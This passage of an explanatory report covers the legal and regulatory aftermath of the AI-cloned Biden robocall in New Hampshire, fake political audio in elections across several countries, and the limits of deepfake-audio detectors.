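The FCC published no statement from Simington with the order, but he had explained his objection to fines three weeks earlier, in an unrelated case about advertising during children's television. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own proceedings without a jury. Simington vowed to oppose every fine until the FCC had formally determined the limits of its own powers after that ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024). Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent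 From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024) adds that he asked for a formal inquiry. His dissent in the Kramer case was almost certainly about procedure, and it doesn't show what he thought of the call.

### Are AI voices "artificial"?

The best-known response to the call was a ruling under a different law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that these words cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the ruling gave state attorneys general the right to pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

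The ruling played little part in Kramer's punishment, because his fine rests entirely on the caller ID law. His message was also a recording, so the TCPA already covered it as a "prerecorded" voice. The ruling matters more for calls in which software generates speech live. Nothing in those calls is prerecorded, so coverage depends on whether the voice counts as "artificial".

The TCPA also restricts political calls less than marketing calls. Campaigns may place prerecorded calls to landlines without consent if they follow other rules, such as identifying the caller and offering a working way to opt out. Calls to mobile phones need consent, although the advocacy group Club for Growth petitioned in 2026 to drop that requirement for political calls, as Rouzer (2026) explains in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*.

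In June 2025 the Supreme Court reduced the weight of all such rulings in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unsolicited faxes. Many trial courts had treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding because the law reserves direct challenges to FCC orders for the appeals courts. The justices held that trial judges must interpret the Act independently, while giving the FCC's view respect.

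A defendant in a TCPA case can therefore argue that a cloned voice is not "artificial", and the judge can agree despite the FCC's ruling that it is. That argument would probably fail, since computer-generated speech is an artificial voice in the ordinary sense of the words. The FCC's ruling is still useful as a persuasive reading of the Act.

### The companies that carried the call

US telephone companies use STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate caller ID and expose spoofing. The company that puts a call onto the network signs it with a grade. By giving the highest grade, A, it tells the other companies that it has verified the caller's right to use the number. Lingo gave Life's spoofed calls an A without checking whether Life had any link to Sullivan's number.

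The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for this in May 2024. Lingo replied that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed all federal rules and industry standards (Fortune, 2024). It also accused the FCC of trying to impose new rules retroactively (WBUR, *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters agrees*, 2024). In August, Lingo settled for $1 million and promised to verify its customers and their numbers more strictly. A month later, Rosenworcel described the company as "ultimately paying" that sum, the only substantial payment anyone is known to have made over the call.

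Lingo had reasons to settle that Kramer, a consultant, lacked. It sells telephone service in all 50 states and needs other companies to accept its calls, and in February the FCC had shown that it could invite those companies to cut Lingo off.

The FCC did not fine Voice Broadcasting or Life, but the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, sued both of them along with Lingo and Kramer. The companies replied that Kramer alone was responsible for the content. Kramer supported this in a radio interview, saying that the company that sent the calls knew nothing. Judge Steven McAuliffe was unconvinced because Voice Broadcasting had proposed the opt-out sentence, which implied that somebody there knew what was in the message and had noticed that it lacked the required opt-out.

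The judge let the claims against the two companies proceed in March 2025. Liability under the TCPA depends on who "initiates" a call. He relied on FCC rulings from 2013 and 2015 that apply the term to companies closely involved in placing a call or knowingly allowing illegal use of their systems. The Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin* three months later, so another judge could now read "initiate" more narrowly.

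No court tested the point, because the companies settled in May. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and accepted a compliance plan. They paid no damages, and each side covered its own legal costs. The plan has several practical parts:

- Clients must sign a statement for every number they want to display.
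- Software checks that a signed statement exists and that it came from the same client.
- An employee listens to each recording and approves or rejects the campaign before dialling starts.
- If the review finds spoofed numbers or intimidating content, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund and alert the authorities.

The software check confirms who signed the statement but not whether the number belongs to them, so Kramer could have signed for Sullivan's number and passed. The listening step is the better safeguard, because an attentive employee who heard a president tell his own supporters not to vote would have had good reason to stop the campaign.

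### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer in several counties with voter suppression, a felony carrying up to seven years in prison per count, and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. The federal court's summary lists 13 counts of each in May 2024. When the cases went to a single trial in Belknap County in June 2025, there were 11 of each.

Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the main question at trial was whether they met the legal definitions of voter suppression and candidate impersonation. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the DNC had not sanctioned it, so the voter suppression law did not apply. They also argued that the calls did not impersonate a candidate, because the message never used Biden's name and he was not a declared candidate in that primary. They tried to direct the jury's anger at the DNC for demoting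 the state.

The jury acquitted him on every count. Jurors do not give reasons, so it is uncertain which argument persuaded them, or whether they believed that he had meant the call as a warning. The straw-poll argument has a weakness, since the DNC eventually dropped its threat and seated the state's delegates. The impersonation argument was stronger, because a law against posing as a candidate is hard to apply when the person imitated is president but has not entered the race.

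### Three voters against Kramer

Nancy Marashio, James Fieseher and Patricia Gingrich were the individual plaintiffs in the civil lawsuit, alongside the League. Each received the call at home on a landline, recognised it as fake and voted anyway. They relied on the TCPA, two New Hampshire laws about political calls and section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting, or attempting to do so.

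The Voting Rights Act claim was the most ambitious. The companies argued that the call was at most misinformation and that it had frightened nobody. McAuliffe answered that the Act also covers attempts, even clumsy and unsuccessful ones. He considered the call threatening because it suggested that people who voted on Tuesday might lose or weaken their vote in November. On this point he followed a New York case about robocalls that had warned voters of legal and financial trouble if they voted by post. In Compliance Magazine reported in 2024 that the US Justice Department had filed a statement supporting the lawsuit.

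McAuliffe also counted the warning that voting would help Trump as a threat, which is harder to accept because campaigns constantly tell people that voting the wrong way will help the other side. The claim that a voter might forfeit a later vote is different because it misstates a legal consequence, and a future case would do better to rely on that claim alone.

Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, and the court entered a default against him in August 2024. Because a defendant in default concedes the facts in the complaint, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc could take them as true when she proposed an outcome in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025).

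The judge found that each voter could claim $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, or $2,500 in all. She tripled this to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, which brought the total for the three voters to $22,500. Kramer's acquittal did not bar the civil claims, because they rested on different laws and a lower standard of proof.

The plaintiffs also asked for an order forbidding Kramer to break the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA or the state laws. Saint-Marc thought that too broad, because a person facing punishment for contempt needs to know exactly what he may not do. Her version listed specific conduct and applied throughout the country. It prohibited:

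- robocall campaigns that deceive and coerce voters into staying away from the polls
- automatically dialled election calls with a recording that convincingly fakes someone's words without consent
- false caller ID on election calls
- prerecorded political messages that do not state who is behind them and who paid
- knowingly misrepresenting where a campaign call comes from

The ban on faked recordings applies only to an "automated telephone dialing system" as the TCPA defines one, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Voice Broadcasting dialled a list of voters that Kramer supplied, so a repeat of the same call might fall outside that ban, though it would still break several of the others.

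The court entered judgment on 21 November 2025. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the three voters, Insurance Journal reported. He said he had never responded to the lawsuit "because I was already acquitted on 22 counts". This explanation doesn't fit the dates, because the default came ten months before the acquittal.

The decision is a weaker precedent than its supporters suggest. Caren Short of the League called it a "critical precedent", and Free Speech For People, which helped to represent the plaintiffs, describes it as important for future cases about AI and voter intimidation. But nobody appeared to argue against it, and Saint-Marc assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under section 11(b), a question on which courts disagree. A defendant with a lawyer would contest both that assumption and the reading of "threat".

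### Why the $6 million is not yet a debt

The FCC gave Kramer 30 days to pay, and CyberScoop reported at the time that the Justice Department would step in if he did not. Kramer told the Associated Press in June 2025 that he would not pay, and he was still refusing in December.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court made clear in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* that Steve Kramer did not have to pay the FCC's fine for the robocall. The case concerned fines of about $57 million on AT&T and $47 million on Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies argued that the FCC had violated their constitutional right to a jury, much as the SEC had in *Jarkesy*. Eight of the nine justices rejected this argument because an FCC forfeiture order does not oblige anybody to pay.

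Chief Justice John Roberts said the FCC cannot use such an order to seize assets or place a claim on property. The sum earns no interest, there is no penalty for ignoring it, and the FCC may not hold an unpaid order against anyone in its other proceedings. The order's only legal effect is to let the Justice Department sue. If it does, a jury decides the facts as if the FCC had never found any. The defendant can also dispute the FCC's reading of the law, and Roberts cited *McLaughlin* for this point.

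Despite Simington's objection, then, the FCC may go on issuing these orders without a jury because they bind nobody. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service expects that more recipients may now decline to pay and wait to see whether they are sued. It also notes that the Justice Department may choose not to sue because it has its own priorities and limited resources. The carriers had paid before going to court, partly because no telephone company wants to defy its main regulator, but Kramer has no such relationship to protect.

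The FCC used the same procedure against Kramer, so the same reasoning should apply to him. He owes three voters $22,500 under a court judgment, but the government cannot now collect anything from him. The judgment is also easier to enforce than the FCC's penalty. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in December 2025 that they would consider further steps if he did not pay.

There appears to be no public report of a Justice Department suit to collect the fine, though a new filing could go unnoticed for a while. The department has until late September 2029, five years from the order, to sue.

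In a trial over the fine, the government would have to prove that Kramer knowingly displayed a false number and meant to defraud or harm someone. It has his emailed instructions to use Sullivan's number and his recorded statement that choosing it was "a deliberate move by me". Unlike in the Belknap County trial, it would hardly matter whether the primary was a real election or whether Biden was a candidate, because the caller ID law applies to any call.

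## How did authorities and platforms handle fake audio in other elections?

Between February 2023 and August 2026, fake recordings of politicians spread in Nigeria, Britain, Taiwan, the Philippines, India, Ghana and Pakistan. The forgers mostly used social media, messaging apps or email, so the police had no telephone records like those that led to Steve Kramer. In the best-documented of these cases, no court appears to have punished the maker.

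### Two British clips

On 8 October 2023, the opening day of the Labour Party conference in Liverpool, a pseudonymous account on X posted a recording in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to abuse his staff. The account's owner claimed a sound engineer had confirmed it was genuine. Within days the clip had about 1.5 million views.

Starmer's opponents were among the first to call the audio fake. Simon Clarke, a Conservative member of parliament, told people to ignore it, and the Conservative security minister, Tom Tugendhat, asked them not to pass it on. According to The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*, an analysis by the British government also found the audio to be fake, but the public never learned how it reached that conclusion. The fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote in *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying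 he hates Liverpool* that Tugendhat did not respond when it asked what his assessment was based on.

The detection company Reality Defender estimated a 75% probability that the clip had been manipulated. It had only a re-encoded copy of a copy, and its chief executive suspected that the forger had added background noise to evade detectors. On 11 October, Full Fact reported in *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* (2023) that it had found nothing to suggest the clip was genuine but could not be sure that AI had produced it. The Conservatives' statements are arguably better evidence of manipulation than the 75% score, since the party had a political interest in the clip being real.

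X left the recording up. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company had ignored Labour officials' requests to remove it (*Battle With X Over Starmer Deepfake Highlights UK Election Worry*, 2024). The account's owner, whom no public report names, had once written a post that favoured smearing Starmer and admitted to lying about him. That post has since disappeared.

A second fake from the same month, in which Starmer appears to say he hates Liverpool, circulated again just before Labour's 2025 conference, when he was prime minister. Full Fact reported in *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025) that one copy had more than 270,000 views on X and another had more than 240,000 on TikTok. The press had widely reported the recording as a fake two years earlier, but people could still post it.

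The clip of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, was about Remembrance events rather than an election. It spread on Facebook and X on Friday 10 November 2023, the day before a pro-Palestinian march was due in London on Armistice Day. In the clip, a voice like Khan's, played over a photograph of him, suggested holding the Remembrance events another weekend so that the march could go ahead, according to Full Fact's *No evidence clip of Sadiq Khan supposedly calling for 'Remembrance weekend'*.

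Specialist officers at the Metropolitan Police examined the clip of Sadiq Khan and called it "artificial audio", but concluded that it "does not constitute a criminal offence", as the BBC reported in *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*. The force announced this on 11 November, a day after the clip spread. Because the officers had found no offence, they had no reason to look for the person who made the clip.

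A BBC journalist went further than the police and reached the man whose account had shared the clip first. He gave his name only as Henry, said he had found the clip on TikTok and denied making it. When the journalist said that nobody had shared it before him, he declined to comment, according to *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*. If he was telling the truth, somebody else had posted it on TikTok earlier, which only TikTok could easily have checked.

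The Independent's *Fake audio clips nearly caused 'serious disorder', says Sadiq Khan* quotes Khan as saying that the clip almost caused "serious disorder" and that its creator "got away with it". The country was already arguing bitterly about the march, so it is hard to say how much tension the clip added. Khan's complaint about the law is easier to confirm, because the police examined the clip, believed it was fake and still closed the matter.

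### Taiwan before and after the 2024 election

In August 2023, someone emailed several Taiwanese newsrooms a 57-second audio file, offering it as an inside story. In it, a voice like that of presidential candidate Ko Wen-je mocked a rival, Vice President Lai Ching-te, over Lai's recent trip to the United States. According to 404 Media, the voice claimed that people who attended Lai's events there had each received $800, probably in New Taiwan dollars (about US$25).

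Sending the file to journalists gave them a chance to check it before voters heard it. Ko's party took the matter to the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau, and prosecutors described the file as false information passed off as genuine. In Taipei Times' *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert*, a prosecutor also said that a separate fake story about American wiretapping seemed to come from a foreign source hiding behind a virtual private network, but that finding did not cover the Ko recording.

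Other clips went straight to the public, including a video on YouTube and Facebook in which Lai appeared to call himself "immoral Lai" and say that his own party was full of scandals. The Taiwan FactCheck Center sent the audio to forensic experts, who judged it synthetic. It also pointed out that no other outlet had covered such an outlandish remark. Checking for news coverage works well for a public statement but poorly for a supposedly secret conversation.

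On the day of Taiwan's election, 13 January 2024, audio clips appeared on YouTube in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the candidates. Gou had left the race in November and had endorsed no one. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) attributed the clips to Storm-1376, a group it links to the Chinese Communist Party, also known as Spamouflage. YouTube removed them before they reached a wide audience. Microsoft said it had not previously seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

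This is the clearest public attribution in these cases, though it names a group of operators and no individual. Microsoft called the audio only "suspected" AI, so the attribution presumably rests on the company's long tracking of the group's accounts. Analysts who have followed an operation for years can recognise its posts without knowing how it made a particular file.

In July 2026 a dispute arose over the YouTube video "You Can't Get Rid of Oil", whose producer allegedly used AI to imitate Lai, by then president. The AI Incident Database lists reports that the producer came under scrutiny, the Criminal Investigation Bureau responded, and the ruling and opposition parties clashed over the video. Unlike in the earlier cases, the authorities apparently had a producer to question.

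### A false military order in the Philippines

The fake with the most dangerous subject appeared in the Philippines in April 2024, also outside an election campaign. A voice like President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s, played over still images of ships in the South China Sea, said he had told soldiers to retaliate against China if necessary. Vera Files documented that the voice also called an alleged agreement between his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, and China a form of treason. The president commands the armed forces, which were about to begin their annual joint exercises with American forces.

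In *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, Zagrusvon (2025) estimated when the video was uploaded. YouTube's page for it no longer existed, so she used outside analytics for Dapat Balita, the channel that uploaded it. These placed the upload between 8 p.m. on 19 April and 8 p.m. on 20 April. The president's communications office published its first warning on Facebook at 8:31 p.m. on 23 April, so the clip had been public for between 72 and 97 hours.

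One passage of the dissertation gives a Pacific time for this warning that would be the following afternoon in Manila. But news outlets were already reporting the warning overnight, so it must have been issued on the evening of 23 April.

Marcos's office did not need forensic evidence, since it knew whether he had given such an order. The delay probably happened because the office had not noticed the clip. Domestic news outlets do not seem to have raised the alarm either, since they reported the clip only after the warning. In Britain and Slovakia, the targets learned of the clips within hours because well-known people or large accounts were sharing them.

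The authorities acted quickly after the warning. By 25 April the channel was gone, but another account with the same name had reposted the video. The justice secretary told the National Bureau of Investigation to find those responsible, according to Inquirer's *NBI ordered to investigate deep fake video of President* (2024). Officials later said they had worked with Google, Meta, TikTok and X to remove copies. Zagrusvon found no sign that any platform had ever put a warning label on the clip.

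The search for the clip's maker produced conflicting leads. Mangaluz (2024) reported in *Foreign entities eyed in Marcos deepfake clip* that a Palace official said on 25 April that the government was looking into foreign involvement. Police found that the managers of a Dapat Balita Facebook page were in the Philippines and Pakistan. On 27 April the communications office announced a "possible source" whose role was still under investigation, and a senior congressman then suggested that the clip came from the south of the country. No public account seems to name the possible source or report a charge.

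Deleting the channel also left outside researchers without the original file and its view count. Zagrusvon could not find an archived copy of the page, so she could date the upload only to within a day. YouTube may have kept its own records, but only the company and the police could use them to check the official version of events.

### Days before the vote in Nigeria and Ghana

Nigeria had a similar case seven months before Slovakia's. On 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential election, Nigerians began sharing a recording of a supposed conversation in which opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar, his running mate and a state governor discussed rigging the vote with the electoral commission's help. Leadership (2023) reported that an aide to Atiku denounced the clip the same day.

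The technical evidence against the recording is inconsistent. CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections* reports that a tool called Deepware rated it 97% fake, but then concludes that somebody had spliced it together from several recordings of the men's real voices. A technology expert told Leadership that it was made with AI voice cloning and named two commercial services as examples of available tools. Splicing and cloning are different methods, so at least one of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete. The recording was probably fake, but the evidence for that is weaker than in the Slovak case.

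Nigeria had an alliance of 12 fact-checking organisations for the election. But according to the Reuters Institute, people shared huge amounts of doctored material on WhatsApp, where fact-checks cannot follow files into private groups. The Nigerian reports on the Atiku clip mention no action by a platform or the police.

Fact-checkers had more time in Ghana. A supposed leaked recording of Mahamudu Bawumia, the vice president and a presidential candidate, was on Facebook and YouTube by 3 December 2024 and on TikTok a day later. In it he seemed to call Ghanaians gullible. According to dates collected by PolitiFact, Fact Check Ghana judged it AI-generated on 5 December and GhanaFact did the same on 6 December. Both findings came before the vote on 7 December, but an equally fast response to the Nigerian clip would have come too late.

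### When a party publishes the recording

Hours before voting began in the state of Maharashtra in November 2024, India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted four "leaked recordings" on its X account. In the recordings, voices like those of opposition politicians Supriya Sule and Nana Patole asked for cash in exchange for bitcoin and promised there would be no investigation. A BJP spokesperson repeated the allegation at a press conference the next morning, according to The News Minute's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule, Patole, alleges poll fraud*.

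The fact-checking organisation BOOM ran the clips through a detector from TrueMedia.org, a US non-profit, and found substantial evidence of AI in three of them. The fourth lasted only five seconds, too short for a reliable result. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit also tested the clips. According to ThePrint, the unit sends a recording to outside forensic experts only after at least three tools have flagged it. Logically Facts reported that detectors from TrueMedia, Hiya and Hive all found signs of AI.

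The unit's caution seems justified, because The Quint got contradictory results from TrueMedia for the same clip. The tool first flagged it as manipulated but found little evidence of manipulation when the journalists uploaded it as an audio file. They also compared the voice attributed to Patole with a recent interview and found that it did not match. The mismatch suggests that the clip is fake, made with either a poor voice clone or an impersonator.

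Sule complained to the Election Commission and the cyber police, naming Gaurav Mehta, an audit firm employee whose voice was also in the clips, and a former police officer who had made the same allegations. Ajit Pawar, the state's deputy chief minister, backed the BJP's claim despite the denial, and government investigators searched Mehta's home as part of a real inquiry into a bitcoin fraud, as Candid.Technology reported. Voters who heard about the search could easily have taken it as confirmation that the recordings were genuine.

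Fake audio is also used in disputes within a party. On 10 August 2026 an Instagram page called Pakistan Connect posted a supposed argument in a WhatsApp group between two politicians of Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, the party of the former prime minister Imran Khan. One voice accused the other of taking money over candidacies for a lawyers' council. Soch Fact Check concluded that the recording was probably AI-generated, after DeepFake-O-Meter, a free detection platform, gave it high AI scores and a second system, GODDS, found signs of manipulation. Because the exchange supposedly took place in a private group, outsiders again could not tell whether it had happened.

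### Recordings that politicians call fake

Sometimes a politician says a recording is fake and nobody can establish whether that is true. These recordings need a different response, because removing a genuine one would hide evidence from voters.

The best-studied example is from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader there, released a 26-second recording in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called it "machine-generated" and told people never to trust an audio clip without an attributable source. On 25 April Annamalai released a second, clearer 56-second clip, in which the voice disparaged Thiagarajan's party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" and said nobody had admitted to being the source.

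For *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023), Rest of World gave both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, WITNESS's network of experts, and three teams tested them separately.

- DeepMedia, a detection company, could not decide on the first clip because of its noise. Its software rated the second authentic with 87% confidence.
- Reality Defender called the first clip "very likely fake", partly because words were missing as if a voice converter had failed to reproduce them. It judged the second likely authentic.
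- Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II collected 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches and measured how far each clip differed from that voice. The second stayed within their limit throughout. The first matched at the beginning and then drifted, which they thought might be due to noise.

All three teams therefore accepted the second clip and disagreed about the first. Since the Naples method compares a voice with a known person's speech, a very good clone could in principle pass it. DeepMedia also based its verdict on the argument that no text-to-speech system could easily produce English with a southern Indian accent at that quality. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be much weaker today, when free models can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

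The tests could not show who had recorded the conversation, when it took place or what Thiagarajan had said before and after the extract. The second clip does not confirm the first, since people who hold one genuine recording could still forge another. The accusation of a $3.6 billion fraud came only from the clip that nobody could authenticate.

Thiagarajan had some support for his denial of the first clip but almost none for the second. He published his own analysis of the first, citing its distortions, and pointed to an Indian politician's cloned campaign video from 2020 as proof that such forgeries were possible. A few weeks after the clips came out, he lost the finance ministry in a reshuffle but stayed in the state cabinet. Rest of World described the case as possibly India's first prominent example of the liar's dividend, a description that fits the second clip well.

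People can also doubt a recording that its supposed speaker wants them to believe. In May 2023, while rumours circulated that the Sudanese paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was dead, his account posted an audio message. Social media users wondered if AI had made it, but an analysis arranged by WITNESS found it very likely authentic. According to Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives*, the Nigerian newspaper People's Gazette stood by another disputed recording from 2023 but suspended the reporter, saying the reporter's online conduct had called the newspaper's integrity into question.

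### Two Indian recordings in court

In December 2025, Sukhbir Singh Badal, who leads an opposition party in the Indian state of Punjab, posted a recording he attributed to Varun Sharma, police chief of Patiala district, and other officers. The speakers seemed to be planning to stop opposition candidates from registering for local elections on 14 December. The police replied that the clip was AI-generated and meant to mislead the public, NDTV reported.

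According to PTC News (2025), the State Election Commission then told the head of the state's police to check whether the clip was authentic. This meant that the accused force was investigating its own denial. On 10 December, the High Court asked for a central government laboratory in Chandigarh to test the clip. According to News Arena India, the judges said the commission should have used an agency outside Punjab's control, but they approved of its decision to send Sharma on leave until after the elections.

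On 4 February 2026, more than seven weeks after the vote, the court again ordered an independent test. In ThePrint's *Send Patiala SSP audio clip to independent agency for forensic test* (2026), a lawyer in the case said the judges had noted that the authorities ignored the first request. Either the recording was real and the claim that it was AI-generated had protected the police for the whole campaign, or it was fake and Sharma had lost his role in the election because of it.

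The case of the Manipur tapes has taken even longer. The leaked 48-minute recording allegedly shows that N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of Manipur, and other officials were complicit in violence against the Kuki-Zo minority in 2023. A Kuki rights group asked the Supreme Court for a court-supervised investigation, according to EastMojo (2025). India's central forensic laboratory told the court that it could not give an opinion. The Wire reported that one judge complained of "wishy-washy answers" and said the experts had misunderstood the question, which was whether the voice was Singh's.

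In August 2026 the National Forensic Sciences University reported that the recordings had been manipulated, and the court ordered it to share the report with the Kuki group, according to Bakshi (2026) in *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated, Says NFSU Analysis*. The central government's lawyer called the tapes "clearly manipulated", according to Bar and Bench's *Audio clip linking former Manipur CM Biren Singh to Manipur violence*. The words may still be Singh's, however, because someone can manipulate a genuine recording by cutting or rearranging it.

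The Kuki group also has reason to want its own expert to read the report. The university belongs to the central government, which the BJP runs, and Singh is a BJP politician. A judge on the case has called the university a premier institution whose findings deserve trust.

In December 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered a forensic test of a clip that allegedly contained the voice of a senior police officer in Uttar Pradesh. It chose a laboratory in another state, ordered the officer to provide a voice sample and asked the petitioner for the original recording or a link to it. It also made the laboratory's director personally responsible for keeping the test free of outside influence, according to The Week's *SC orders forensic test of UP DIG's voice clip* (2025). The court quashed a criminal case against the petitioner, a senior citizen.

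Such precautions may be necessary. In June 2026 a forensic expert alleged that two senior Punjab police officers had offered him a million rupees for a favourable report on a disputed video of the state's chief minister. Police in neighbouring Haryana arrested two men, according to Prokerala's *Bhagwant Mann video row* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and rival parties govern the two states.

### Makers, delays and channels

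The table omits penalty collection because there were no penalties to collect. It also omits the software used, because nobody publicly established which software produced any of the recordings.

| Recording | Time to public debunking | Person identified | Platform action | Official outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Atiku, February 2023 | Same day, by the candidate's aide | None | None reported | None reported |
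| Britain, Starmer, October 2023 | Same day, by Conservative politicians; three days, by Full Fact | None | X left it up | None reported |
| Britain, Khan, November 2023 | About a day, by the police | An early sharer, "Henry" | None reported | No offence found |
| Taiwan, Gou, January 2024 | Not recorded | A group, Storm-1376 | YouTube removed it quickly | None reported |
| Philippines, Marcos, April 2024 | Three to four days | An unnamed "possible source" | YouTube channel gone within six days | Investigation; no charge reported |
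| Maharashtra, Sule and Patole, November 2024 | Around voting day | The BJP, as distributor | None reported | Complaint; result not reported |
| Ghana, Bawumia, December 2024 | Two days | None | None reported | None reported |
| Pakistan, party argument, August 2026 | Not recorded | None | None reported | None reported |
| Tamil Nadu, Thiagarajan, 2023 (disputed) | Second clip judged authentic | Annamalai, as distributor | None reported | None reported |
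| Punjab, Sharma, December 2025 (disputed) | No independent finding by February 2026 | Badal, as distributor | None reported | Officer on leave during the vote |
| Manipur, Singh (disputed) | Laboratory reported manipulation in August 2026 | Source not reported | None reported | Case before the Supreme Court |

No one publicly named the maker of any of the eight fakes. The distributors were often easy to find because they were politicians or parties posting under their own names, as Harabin and Marček had done in Slovakia. Rules that depend on finding the maker would have had little effect in these cases, but rules for distributors would have applied to the BJP's account on the day it posted the clips.

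The target or another politician usually issued a denial quickly, sometimes within hours, but Full Fact and the Ghanaian fact-checkers needed two or three days to reach their findings. The British and Philippine governments and the London police announced conclusions without detailed evidence, and the Patiala police did much the same. This makes it harder for official statements to settle such disputes. The Philippine statement that no order existed was easy to believe because military commanders could have contradicted it, but nobody outside the Patiala police could test their conclusion.

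The Slovak and Nigerian clips and the recording from Iraqi Kurdistan that later reached Meta's Oversight Board were all presented as secret conversations about rigging a vote. Such conversations are hard to disprove because even real ones would leave no public record.

X left up the Starmer clip, and copies of the related Liverpool fake were still spreading on X and TikTok in 2025. Regulators and fact-checkers could not reach WhatsApp groups. YouTube removed the Gou recording, which was linked to a foreign state, and the Marcos recording, which the government requesting its removal considered a matter of national security. Starmer's party was in opposition when it asked X to remove his clip. Two removals are too few to show whether YouTube had better rules or faced more powerful complainants.

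## How reliably can a cloned voice be detected and traced to a tool?

Detection software gave conflicting results in several of these cases. One tool gave The Quint opposite results for the same Indian clip, and three expert teams disagreed about a recording of the minister Palanivel Thiagarajan. Much of this comes from how detectors work and which recordings their developers train them on.

### From recording to verdict

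A detector turns a recording into a single score and compares the score with a threshold. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested three typical systems at Microsoft, which all follow the same steps:

1. The software cuts out the pauses and reduces the sound to telephone quality.
2. It computes features, which are numbers describing each short slice of speech. One system measures the energy in 64 frequency bands. The other two use WavLM, a speech model with about 317 million parameters that learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings.
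3. A classifier, a neural network trained on clips labelled real or fake, turns the features into one number for "fake" and one for "real".
4. The software takes half the difference between the two numbers as the score. A high score points to a fake.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the software flags the clip.

Cutting out the pauses stops a detector from using them to tell real clips from fake ones. In some older test collections, the silences differed between the two, so a detector could do well without learning anything about voices.

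Lowering a detector's threshold for calling a clip fake catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 2% misses two in every hundred fakes and flags two in every hundred genuine clips, compared with 50 of each for random guessing.

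The equal error rate makes detectors look better than they are in use, because researchers find the balanced threshold afterwards, when they already know which clips are fake. A fact-checker has to choose a threshold beforehand. When Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) fixed the thresholds in advance in *Reality Check*, detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged clips that are fake, fell from 91% to as low as 65%. The balanced threshold may also produce too many false alarms to be useful. One of Microsoft's systems had an equal error rate of 4.8% on a mixture of public test sets, but it missed 15.3% of the fakes when limited to flagging 1% of genuine speech.

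### Lab scores and real recordings

Researchers trained many free detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a public collection whose fakes were made with software from 2018 or earlier. These detectors do extremely well on the collection's test recordings but much worse on recent clones.

In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) measured how much detection accuracy drops for politicians' voices. They took 2,000 genuine clips of 40 speakers from the sound archive of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. They made 20,000 fully synthetic clips with ten cloning systems, altered part of the speech in another 16,000, and ran three detectors. AASIST and a lighter version of it, both trained on ASVspoof 2019, had equal error rates of 50% and 54%, up from about 1% on that benchmark. The rate for DF-Arena-1B, a far larger model trained on many languages, rose from 1.1% to 34%.

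AASIST still caught 91% of the fakes, but only because it labeled nearly everything fake, including 90% of the genuine speeches. DF-Arena flagged 42% of the genuine speeches. The partly altered clips also lower average performance. On fully cloned speech, DF-Arena's equal error rate averaged 17% for voice conversion and 27% for text-to-speech, with large differences between tools. It caught every clip from OpenVoice-v2 but only 48% of those from the free model Qwen3-TTS.

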